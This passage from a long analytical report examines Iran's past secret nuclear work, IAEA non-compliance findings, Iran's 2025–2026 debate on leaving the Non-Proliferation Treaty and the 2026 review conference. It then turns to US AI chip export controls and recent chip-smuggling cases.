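In May 2025 the IAEA reported on four sites that Iran had never declared. It concluded that three of them belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, 2025). The table draws on the fuller account in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

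| Site | What the IAEA thinks Iran did there | What became of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Used undeclared uranium metal to make neutron sources, at least twice in 2003 | Iran cleared it in 2003–04 and removed the rubble |
| Varamin | Ran a pilot plant for converting uranium, set up in 1997 | Iran emptied it in 2003–04; inspectors found uranium particles in 2020 |
| Marivan | Carried out four full-scale hemispherical explosive tests in 2003 and planned another with uranium | Inspectors found uranium particles in 2020; Iran later demolished a control bunker |
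| Turquzabad | Stored nuclear material or contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018 | Iran emptied it in 2018–19; inspectors found uranium particles in 2019 |

Neutron sources and implosion tests serve no purpose in a power programme. Under William Foster's 1968 criterion, which is based on an activity's purpose, this work would breach the treaty's ban on manufacturing weapons as well as its safeguards rules.

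### Two findings of non-compliance

The Board's September 2005 finding did not rule on AMAD, because the IAEA had only just begun to receive much of its information about weapons work. Twenty-two members voted for the finding, Venezuela voted against it, and twelve abstained. India voted in favour despite its own complaints about the treaty, probably to protect its new nuclear deal with Washington. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006.

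On 12 June 2025, nineteen Board members voted for the second finding, eleven abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* cites diplomats as saying that reporting Iran to the Security Council would again require a separate resolution. The Board did not have to establish a motive for either finding, because a state that hides nuclear material breaks its safeguards agreement whatever its reasons.

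### How far to trust the archive

Iran says the archive is a fake. Its mission to the United Nations called it "laughably absurd" that Iran would leave such papers in a random warehouse. Israel is Iran's enemy, and its government was campaigning against the 2015 nuclear deal when it revealed the documents. Israeli officials estimate that they took about a fifth of the collection, some 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files. They also decided which documents the Harvard team would see. The team had no authentication experts and nobody who read Farsi. Arnold and colleagues still think the archive is real, because it is so detailed and agrees so well with what was already public.

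The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *The Iranian Nuclear Archive* (2019) also describes a plan for five 10-kiloton weapons. This adds little confirmation, because it relies on the same documents Israel seized and the foundation favours a hard line on Iran.

The evidence from before the raid is more useful. By 2011 the IAEA had used information from several governments, its own inquiries and Iran itself to describe a structured programme that ended in 2003. The uranium particles are physical evidence that nobody could have forged on paper, but they show only that uranium was present, not what Iran did with it. According to The Jerusalem Post, much of the 2025 report rests on evidence from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, so the report is not a fully independent check on the archive.

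Iran told the IAEA in 2015 that AMAD had never existed as a weapons programme. It said it had developed the detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and that a foreign weapons expert had come to help make tiny industrial diamonds. The IAEA accepted that such detonators have civilian and conventional military uses. Iran also said that a building at Parchin had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but inspectors' samples contained no trace of them. Hibbs says that until about 2008 Iran was willing to discuss some of the intelligence because it knew that part of it was genuine, and that it only later insisted that all of it was false.

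### Why the main project stopped

US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007). By "nuclear weapons programme" they meant weapon design and secret uranium work, not Iran's declared enrichment. They attributed the halt mainly to international pressure after the exposure of Iran's hidden facilities, and said it suggested "a cost-benefit approach". The evidence included Iranian drawings and intercepted military calls, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran Concludes that Iran's Nuclear Weapon Effort* (2007).

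The estimate caused an uproar in Washington. According to the CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, the outcry over the estimate's opening words overshadowed the rest, which included a judgement that Iran was at least keeping its options open. The archive supports both the opening words and that judgement. Arnold and colleagues found that Iran stopped the large, visible projects in late 2003 but went on filling technical gaps, openly where the research had a plausible civilian purpose and secretly where it did not.

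Kraglund (2014), in *Possible effects of the 2003 invasion of Iraq on the nuclear programs*, argues that the American invasion was the main reason Iran suspended enrichment and signed the Additional Protocol in 2003. The timing fits, but Kraglund set out to explain governments by their actions rather than by domestic politics, which favours an external threat as the answer. Arnold and colleagues mention several other possible reasons for the halt in weapons work. Inspectors had started visiting Iran's hidden facilities, talks with Britain, France and Germany were beginning, and members of Khan's network were giving secrets to the Americans.

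The invasion also removed Saddam, whose possible bomb had been one reason for Iran to want its own. It put a large American army on Iran's border, which made a bomb more valuable to Iran but also raised the risk of an attack before the bomb was finished. Iran had no quick way to produce the uranium, so it could not expect to finish in time. Stopping was the sensible choice for a frightened government, and Debs and Monteiro's theory of preventive attack would predict it.

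### Deterrence, hedging, momentum and status

Deterrence fits the record best as a motive, though it is unclear whom Iran most wanted to deter. When its leaders decided to build weapons in the late 1990s, the war with Iraq had been over for about ten years. But UN inspections in Iraq were breaking down, and the US government was publicly insisting that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, Iran's eastern neighbour, tested theirs in May 1998. Arnold and colleagues also consider fear of the United States and Israel, and the possibility that Iran, like Saddam, wanted a bomb so that it could act more aggressively in the region. Iran's choice of the Shahab-3 missile does not settle the question, because the missile could reach Israel as well as Iraq but also had more room for a bulky warhead than Iran's shorter-range missiles.

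Farago defends the security explanation by comparing Iran in the mid-1980s with North Korea in the early 1990s. Both governments feared for their survival, but Iran restarted its nuclear programme despite Khomeini's religious objections, while Kim Jong Il agreed to freeze North Korea's in 1994 despite opposition from the army. Farago argues that they chose differently because Iran needed a deterrent against an enemy with chemical weapons and powerful friends, whereas North Korea needed economic help to prevent collapse.

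The comparison is useful because it shows that fear can lead a government either to build a bomb or to give one up in a deal. But "security" can explain almost any decision if it covers both military defence and economic rescue. Farago's own history also shows that self-preservation was not Iran's only aim. Some officials wanted a bomb before the war, and Iran prolonged the fighting in 1982 by invading Iraq in the hope of overthrowing Saddam.

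Many analysts think that Iran has been hedging, acquiring the ability to build a bomb quickly while stopping short of building one. This description fits the years after 2003 much better than it fits AMAD, which had a budget for five weapons. Israeli officials estimate that about 70 per cent of AMAD's staff moved to a successor organisation under Fakhrizadeh, and that Iran sorted and indexed the project's papers in 2015 and 2016. Albright and colleagues report that Iran also went on building the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, which AMAD had planned for making weapons material, until Western governments exposed it in 2009. Hedging describes Iran's conduct more than its motives, since a government may keep the option of a bomb because it fears attack, wants status, or cannot agree on whether to go further.

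Bureaucratic momentum explains some of this continuity. Fakhrizadeh and many of his colleagues moved from one organisation to the next, and Arnold and colleagues do not know whether political leaders or only technical experts approved the research that continued after 2003. But momentum is a poor explanation for the main project, because the leadership appears to have approved it and then shut most of it down.

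Status probably mattered too. The 2007 estimate lists prestige and regional influence among Iran's goals, and Beheshti argued in 1979 that Iran still needed the shah's nuclear programme because its ambitions in the region had not changed. The secrecy of AMAD is evidence against status as the main motive. The planned nuclear test would have ended that secrecy, but it fits either motive because prestige and deterrence both depend on others knowing about the weapon.

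### Whether the programme's papers mention the treaty's inequality

No published document from inside the programme is known to give the treaty's inequality as a reason for building a bomb. Arnold and colleagues report none, although some of the binders are devoted to Iran's relations with the IAEA. Those binders contain official letters and, according to Israeli officials, evidence that Iran sometimes knew inspectors' questions in advance.

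The lack of such a document is only weak evidence. The archive covers mainly technical work between 1999 and 2003, and Arnold and colleagues say it does not explain the original decision. Israel also had much more reason to publicise warhead plans than a discussion of Iran's grievances or fears. Minutes of the committee that approved AMAD would be far more informative, but none are publicly known.

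The files give more support to the complaint about civilian technology. Iran told the IAEA that sanctions had made it hard to buy nuclear equipment, and it used other companies to hide that it was the buyer. Foreign refusals to sell may well explain some of the secret purchasing for enrichment, but not why Iran made neutron sources.

Iranian politicians have often publicly denounced "nuclear apartheid." Khomeini was also angry at the nuclear powers. He called the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki evil and saw nuclear weapons as a product of Western imperialism, but he concluded that Iran should therefore not have them.

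## Iran's case for leaving the treaty: speeches, bills and opinion surveys

Iran's government has complained about unfairness more often than those of Iraq, Libya or North Korea did. On 17 September 2005, a week before the IAEA Board first found Iran in non-compliance, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told the UN General Assembly that powerful states wanted to impose "nuclear apartheid" by denying other treaty members peaceful nuclear technology. Iran had halted AMAD, its secret weapons project, two years earlier, so the speech is poor evidence of why that project began. Iran's later negotiations and its long debate about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty are better tests of whether the complaint affects the government's actions.

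### The claimed right to enrich

The Indian politician Jaswant Singh had used the phrase "nuclear apartheid" in 1998 to defend India's nuclear tests, objecting that a few states kept nuclear weapons for themselves. Ahmadinejad applied the phrase mainly to civilian technology and said that Iran's religious principles forbade it to seek nuclear weapons. He raised the other two complaints more briefly, by proposing a UN committee to study complete disarmament and investigate how Israel had obtained the means to make nuclear weapons.

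In November 2004 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, in a text that called the suspension voluntary and recognised Iran's treaty rights "without discrimination". In August 2005 the three governments offered a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel if Iran gave up making its own, and Iran refused. Imported fuel would have met the needs of a power programme, but it would not have satisfied a government that wanted the same rights as Japan, which enriches uranium, or one that wanted to keep the means of making a bomb.

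The 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers is better evidence that equal status mattered. For 15 years Iran was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, limits that no other treaty member faced. In return it got relief from sanctions and a promise that the others would eventually treat its programme like that of any other member without nuclear weapons. Iran's leaders could evidently accept unequal treatment if it was temporary and brought enough sanctions relief. The end date also had practical value because Iran could expand enrichment once the limits expired, and American critics attacked the deal for allowing this.

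Iranian politicians were already threatening to leave the treaty in 2006. In February, after the IAEA's Board had reported Iran to the Security Council, Ahmadinejad hinted that Iran might reconsider its membership. In May, members of parliament wrote to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan that they might force the government to withdraw. The Council imposed sanctions that December, but Iran stayed in the treaty. In January 2020, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif again threatened withdrawal if European governments sent the dispute back to the Council.

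Iran's complaint about enrichment is hard to use as a reason for leaving, because Article IV recognises the right to peaceful nuclear energy as a right of the treaty's members. A government that cares most about that right has good reason to stay and argue. Iran could say that an "inalienable" right would outlast its membership, but other members would no longer have a treaty duty to help it develop nuclear energy.

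### What Iranians told pollsters

Some Iranians are so attached to the nuclear programme that they reject any bargain over it. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, asked 1,418 Iranians online about Iran "stopping its program for developing nuclear energy". Fourteen per cent answered that Iran should not do this however great the benefits, which the researchers classed as a sacred value. The other three possible answers accepted stopping, at least if the benefits were great enough. In a separate group of 579 people asked about nuclear weapons, 13 per cent rejected stopping whatever the benefits. A small earlier study, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), *Emerging sacred values*, did not separate energy from weapons.

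Each participant then judged one of three imaginary deals. In the plain version, Iran would end its programme and hand its facilities to the UN, and Israel would do the same. The other versions added either $40 billion for Iran or a threat of more sanctions if it refused. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, either addition reduced approval of the deal and increased the anger they expected from other Iranians. Neither made a real difference to the other participants, or to anyone in the weapons experiment. Participants were also more likely to think Iran needed nuclear energy to win respect than to think it needed nuclear weapons to do so.

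The evidence for the backfire effect is limited. The drop in approval was statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04); the usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. Only 75 people in the weapons experiment held a sacred value, and the direct comparison between energy and weapons was not significant, so it is uncertain whether the effect is specific to energy. The sample was 83 per cent male and mostly university-educated, and more than 40 per cent lived abroad. However, people who held the programme sacred tended to be closer to the regime, and Dehghani and colleagues argue that they may therefore have political influence out of proportion to their number.

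All three deals put Iran and Israel under the same rule, but equal terms were not enough for people who held the programme sacred, who still liked the deals less than other participants did. The researchers offered no deal that left Israel out, so they could not measure whether equality made a sacrifice more acceptable. The energy deal was also an odd exchange, because Israel has no nuclear power stations to give up.

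The government encouraged these feelings by presenting the dispute as part of a long history of resistance. One minister compared the sanctions to those that non-Muslim Arabs had imposed on the Prophet Muhammad and his followers.

Later surveys asked more directly about weapons. *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*, by Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025) of the University of Maryland, reports telephone interviews with 1,000 Iranians conducted three months after the first Israeli and American attacks. GAMAAN (2025), a research foundation registered in the Netherlands, surveyed Iranians in the month those interviews began, and again in June 2026, after a second war. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki 2026) reports the results of the June survey, which had an online sample of 31,450 people.

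| Subject | Gallagher and colleagues, September–October 2025 | GAMAAN, September 2025 | Maleki, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 51% chose "both atomic bombs and nuclear power", 43% only power, 4% neither | 36% for, 49% against | About 59% against |
| Enrichment | A majority rejected a permanent end to it | 47% would stop it "to prevent another war", 36% would not | – |
| The attacks | 72% agreed that Iran "cannot depend on international law" and must arm itself better | – | 42% called the 2026 war "military aggression"; about 40% saw it as humanitarian intervention |

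The two surveys of autumn 2025 contradict each other on support for the bomb. GAMAAN distributed its 2026 questionnaire through software that Iranians use to get round internet censorship, so it probably reached too many opponents of the government. It weighted the answers to match the literate population, but this cannot fully correct the bias. A telephone survey like Maryland's has the opposite problem, since people may be afraid to criticise the government to a stranger. Fear is a poor explanation for the Maryland result, however, because people who said they wanted the bomb were disagreeing with the supreme leader and the official position at the time that Islam forbids nuclear weapons.

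Changes within the Maryland series are more reliable than any single figure, because the question stayed the same. Support for the bomb hardly changed between 2009 and March 2023 (it was 36 per cent in July 2022). It rose slightly by March 2024, during the Gaza war, and reached 47 per cent in October 2024, after Israel and Iran struck each other's territory. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A majority of Iranians now favor possessing nuclear weapons* (2024) attributes the demand for a bomb mainly to the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 and the sanctions that followed. The Maryland figures fit that account poorly, because support stayed flat for nearly five years after the withdrawal and rose when Israel became a more direct threat. Disappointment with the deal may still have made people quicker to favour a bomb once they felt in danger.

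The Maryland researchers asked about the treaty only indirectly. They asked people to assume that Iran withdrew in order to develop nuclear weapons, and to say what would happen next. Sixty per cent, up 15 points since 2022, expected the United States and others to take military and other action but fail to stop Iran, and 18 per cent expected them to succeed. These answers don't show whether Iranians wanted to leave the treaty or thought it unfair.

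A question about a regional nuclear group bears more directly on equal rules. The group's members would all reject nuclear weapons, share enrichment and research facilities, and monitor one another. Seventy per cent of respondents supported Iran joining, including 56 per cent of those who wanted a bomb. Some people who favour nuclear weapons would apparently consider forgoing them if their neighbours accepted the same rules. But respondents may also have supported the group because it would let Iran keep a share in enrichment and reduce the danger from its neighbours, and only 27 per cent supported the idea strongly.

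### Two wars and a series of bills

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Three days into the war, Iran's foreign ministry said that parliament was preparing a bill to leave the treaty and added that Iran still opposed weapons of mass destruction, according to Reuters' *Iran foreign ministry says parliament is preparing bill to leave NPT* (2025). On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The war lasted twelve days. In July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law that suspended inspections until Iran's nuclear sites were secure.

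Britain, France and Germany then used the "snapback", a procedure in the 2015 deal, to restore the UN's earlier sanctions, which took effect in late September 2025. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. This war lasted 39 days and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. President Trump said the war's purpose was to stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon, as Lederer (2026) reports in *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*.

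| Date | What had just happened | Step towards withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Israeli attack | Parliament starts preparing a bill |
| September 2025 | European governments restore UN sanctions | Lawmakers announce an urgent debate, then agree a draft that is not on the agenda |
| November 2025 | Critical resolution by the IAEA Board | A politician calls withdrawal a "preliminary" option |
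| March 2026 | Second war | A member of parliament introduces a new bill while parliament cannot meet in person |
| August 2026 | Talks stall and American economic pressure grows | A lawmaker says another proposal is under consideration |
| September 2026 | Further threats of attack | Lawmakers submit a bill with "triple urgency", the fastest procedure |
| October–November 2026 | Talks still unresolved | A committee chairman says the bills are ready |

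The March 2026 bill is the one whose contents are best known. According to *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026), it would withdraw Iran from the treaty, repeal the law that carried out the 2015 deal, and make new agreements on peaceful nuclear technology with partner countries. The Guardian Council can veto any such bill, and the supreme leader has the final word on strategic matters, so even a unanimous vote in parliament would not settle the question.

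By late November 2026 none of the bills had taken Iran out of the treaty. On 28 October Ebrahim Azizi, chair of parliament's national security committee, said the legal preparations were complete if the country had the will to act, according to 环球网's *伊朗议会官员：退出《不扩散核武器条约》计划已准备就绪* (2026), a Chinese news report. On 23 November he said parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law urgently but needed a decision from the top leadership, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026), a report on an Israeli news site.

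### The reasons that officials give

Lawmakers point first to the attacks. Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, who proposed the September 2026 bill, argued that Iran had suffered two rounds of attack and that membership now brought it only harm, according to the Egyptian newspaper report *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (فيتو, 2026). This security argument also fits Article X, because foreign bombing of nuclear sites would count as an extraordinary event more easily than anything North Korea cited in 1993.

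A related argument is that the IAEA failed to protect Iran. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), an article by the state broadcaster Press TV, presents the official case that repeated attacks have exposed the failure of international safeguards. It adds that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, is among those calling for Iran to reconsider its membership of the treaty. In Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), a senior member of parliament makes the claim in the title and questions the treaty's relevance after the attacks. Both articles are evidence of what the government wants people to hear, but they don't measure how many Iranians agree.

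The IAEA never promised protection, and its inspectors have no means of defending a site. Iranian officials make a more serious charge, that the agency's critical report and the Board's finding of 12 June 2025 prepared the ground for Israel's attack the next day. Israel had been planning the attack since long before the finding. But inspections do pose a real problem for Iran because what inspectors find can help an enemy choose targets, as Coe and Vaynman describe.

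Officials also say that the treaty no longer benefits Iran. In September 2025, after the sanctions returned, the spokesman for parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Rezaei, said parliament saw "no reason" to remain, according to dpa's *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2025). In March 2026 he wrote that membership "has had no benefit for us". *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reports that many lawmakers were using the same argument in September 2025. The third part of the March bill seems meant to replace the lost benefits with help from friendlier countries. But leaving would not bring back what Iran has lost through sanctions, and could easily lead to more sanctions.

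Unequal treatment is a smaller part of the case for leaving. The March bill's title, "Support for the Nuclear Rights of the Iranian Nation", recalls the older argument about enrichment. But the bill's supporters cited the attacks and the lack of benefits, and they are not known to have said that Iran would stay if the five recognised nuclear powers disarmed or Israel joined the treaty. Iranian diplomats raise disarmament mainly at the treaty's conferences, where many other governments share the complaint.

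### Injury and unfairness in the same attack

In June 2025 Israel and the United States, both nuclear-armed, bombed Iranian sites that were under IAEA safeguards. Each attack strengthened Iran's security motive for leaving the treaty and also its fairness grievance, since Israel had rejected the treaty, the treaty favours the United States, and Iran was a member whose declared sites were open to inspectors. Comparing dates helps to separate the two motives in Iraq and Libya, but it does not work for Iran after June 2025 because the same attacks strengthened both.

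Iran's earlier decision to enrich uranium to 60 per cent is easier to interpret. Enrichment to that level began in April 2021, within days of an explosion at the Natanz plant that Iran blamed on Israel. Neither the treaty's terms nor the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes had changed. Iran was responding to an attack, and perhaps also trying to strengthen its position in talks with Washington that had just begun.

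Iran's demands since then suggest that security is a more urgent motive than fairness. Under the July 2025 law, inspectors could return once the security of Iran's nuclear facilities was guaranteed. In the survey by Gallagher and colleagues, three-quarters of respondents said that Iran should get assurances against another attack on its nuclear programme before it considered European demands. Neither condition would require Israel to join the treaty or the five to disarm. However, Iranians may think it pointless to ask for concessions that nobody will offer.

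American and Israeli officials deny that the attacks were unfair, because they do not regard Iran as an ordinary member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran hid nuclear work for years and had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above what power reactors need and close to the 90 per cent usual in weapons. This record is a strong answer to the complaint that other members, such as Japan, may enrich freely, because Japan has not hidden a weapons programme. It is a weaker defence of the bombing, since nothing in the treaty authorises individual states to attack a member that breaks its safeguards agreement.

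### The quarrel over Iran at the 2026 conference

The treaty's 2026 review conference opened in New York on 27 April, two months after the second war began. Iran's parliament was considering withdrawal, but the country's diplomats submitted five working papers for the conference. The United States insisted that the final document criticise Iran. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) quotes a paragraph from the last draft that expressed concern about unresolved non-compliance and stressed that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". It was the only paragraph still in brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed.

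Iran refused to accept it. According to Flatoff and Kimball, its delegation also objected that the final draft, unlike an earlier one, did not condemn the attacks on Iran's safeguarded facilities. The conference president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, had removed the passages on North Korea's weapons and on the Russian-occupied nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. He decided not to put the document to the conference, so neither Iran nor the United States had to block it formally.

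Iran had a reasonable complaint about the wording. Article II already forbids nuclear weapons to every non-nuclear member, but only while it remains in the treaty. The draft named Iran alone and said "never". However, the Board had found Iran in non-compliance less than a year earlier, and Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites.

In the closing session, Iran's delegate accused the nuclear powers of breaking their duty to disarm. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), he named the United States, Britain, France and the allies they protect, but not Russia or China. A complaint about the treaty's two-tier structure should apply to all five recognised nuclear powers. China is expanding its arsenal quickly, as Chatham House notes in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*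 (2026), and Russia's is one of the two largest in the world. The most likely reason he left them out is that Iran needs their support.

Chatham House also reports that Iran joined Russia and China in blocking a separate decision to strengthen the review process. Under the draft provisions, the five nuclear powers would have discussed their national reports with other members at the next conference. Iran may have refused mainly to snub the United States, which had proposed the separate decision after a month of attacking Iran. Even so, Iran helped to block a modest step that would have made the five powers answer more openly for their arsenals.

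The dispute took attention away from those five, who had worked together to remove calls for urgent disarmament talks. In the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the association's director accuses them of intimidating other members. Elbahtimy, who was in the hall, says the weakened text had left many of the treaty's usual supporters indifferent to whether it passed.

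The American delegate complained that other members had given in to "a violator's demands". If he was right, shared resentment of the nuclear powers may have helped Iran avoid criticism, the indirect effect that Knopf expects. But the conference works by consensus, so Iran could have blocked agreement without sympathy from other members.

### Why Iran has stayed so far

Many analysts think the bills are meant to pressure other governments. In DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026), Rahman Ghahremanpour, an analyst in Tehran, says that talk of withdrawal is aimed mainly at Washington and European capitals, and that Iran's leaders have no consensus for leaving. In the same article, Rezaei calls withdrawal the "best response" to American economic pressure, which makes it sound like a bargaining move.

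Iran International's *Iran's parliament to debate urgent bill on quitting NPT* (2025) reported that on 7 September 2025 parliament would debate a bill to leave the treaty, and that lawmakers could approve the whole bill in a day. Three weeks later, a draft was still not on the agenda. In November 2025 a politician quoted by Iran International said that a final decision might come by the following Tuesday. In September 2026 the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, promised that parliament would take up the bill on the day it arrived. Most of these announcements followed a foreign decision or attack, and none led to a notice of withdrawal.

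A threat made this often becomes less believable, and bargaining is probably not its only purpose. Supporting a bill is an easy way for a member of parliament to look defiant after two wars, since the supreme leader decides whether Iran withdraws. Some members may also sincerely want to leave. But Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the national security committee, thinks Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon. He said in September 2026 that higher officials had given instructions against withdrawal. He warned that even discussing withdrawal in parliament could be damaging, and that announcing it could drive away China and Russia.

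His advice is about timing and risk, not fairness. Under Article X, Iran would have to wait three months after giving notice. Its enemies have already attacked twice, and they could use that time to attack again before Iran had a bomb. North Korea took the same risk in 2003, but it already had fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium, and the United States was busy preparing to invade Iraq. Fear of attack gives Iran a reason to want a bomb, but also a reason not to announce its withdrawal.

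Staying in the treaty while refusing inspections gives Iran much of what it could gain by leaving. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst in Rome, told DW that this approach lets Iran keep others uncertain about its abilities and intentions, and that withdrawal would turn a dispute over compliance into an open declaration of intent. NEWSru.co.il reported on 18 November 2026 that the IAEA's director general did not know where Iran's enriched uranium was or what condition it was in.

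Membership also has some remaining practical value, although some officials say the treaty brings no benefits. Russia still works at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, thinks withdrawal would make such cooperation much harder politically and legally.

By 2026 Iran's grievances and fears were greater than at any earlier time in its membership, but it had still not left the treaty. This is strong evidence that neither grievance nor fear alone produces withdrawal, so the decision seems to depend mostly on what Iran's leaders expect to happen during the notice period and afterwards.

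Those expectations could change. Euronews reported in November 2026 that the American midterm results appeared to have made a new full-scale attack less likely for now. That would make giving notice less risky, but it would also make a bomb less urgent. The leadership has also changed. Ali Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. By late September his son had neither repeated it nor said anything else about such weapons, according to the Russian state news report *Парламент Ирана изучает вопрос о выходе из ДНЯО* (РИА Новости, 2026). Pezeshkian told the UN General Assembly that month that Iran rejected nuclear weapons. On 23 November foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said that the treaty would apply to Iran as long as it remained a member. A week earlier his ministry had said that inspectors could not visit Iran's nuclear facilities while the war continued.

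## Who evades AI chip controls, and why

China has no treaty on AI chips that it could violate or leave. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China under its own export law. The Chinese government never agreed to the restrictions, so smuggling chips to a Chinese buyer breaks American law, and perhaps the law of a country along the way, but not a Chinese commitment. The closest parallel in the nuclear record is a supplier's refusal to sell, as when France blocked Libya's purchase of calutrons in 1973. But the controls limit compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, and they have produced several years of evidence about who evades such limits.

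### The controls in December 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Sellers need a licence from BIS to send the most advanced chips to China, and the requirement also covers later resale abroad. The rules have changed often.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS starts restricting exports of advanced chips to China |
| 2023 | Companies with headquarters in China also need licences for their purchases abroad |
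| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets out a worldwide system of tiers |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider licences for some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and requires licences for five more countries |

The January 2026 change relaxed the rules. Until then, BIS had refused such licences by default. Exporters must still certify, among other things, that the United States has enough of the chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

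The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 concerns remote access, in which a Chinese customer rents computing power from a data centre abroad, so no chip enters China. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that they could not lawfully buy.

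Exporters now need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, an official measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also now need a licence whoever the final customer is, though qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt.

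The legality of some earlier purchases is disputed. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries without licences after BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) maintained that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China was older than that rule and still applied. If BIS is right, those purchases broke the law, but the buyers may have believed they were using a loophole. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's new claims about past remote access contestable.

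### Smugglers and resellers

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. One is a co-founder of the company. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that another, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, the month the US tightened its chip rules.

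A few days before that plea, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). He faces up to 20 years in prison (Uko 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven people charged and two guilty pleas in four cases that prosecutors filed between November 2025 and October 2026. The $974 million total is far below the $2.5 billion alleged in the Super Micro case, so Faisal must have left that case out or counted only part of it.

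Profit is the most likely motive in all these cases. Most of the defendants were business people who stood to earn money from each sale, and nothing reported about them suggests that they acted out of loyalty to China or anger at the controls. But prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knowingly broke the law and don't have to prove why, so court records may contain little about motive even when a defendant had several.

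To profit, the sellers also need buyers who want the chips. American courts can reach a contractor in California much more easily than a customer in Shenzhen, so the prosecutions provide a good deal of evidence about sellers but very little about buyers.

### Megaspeed and its customers

The best evidence about buyers concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company. In three years it went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN report relayed in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). US investigators opened an inquiry in 2024. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed still imported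 $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

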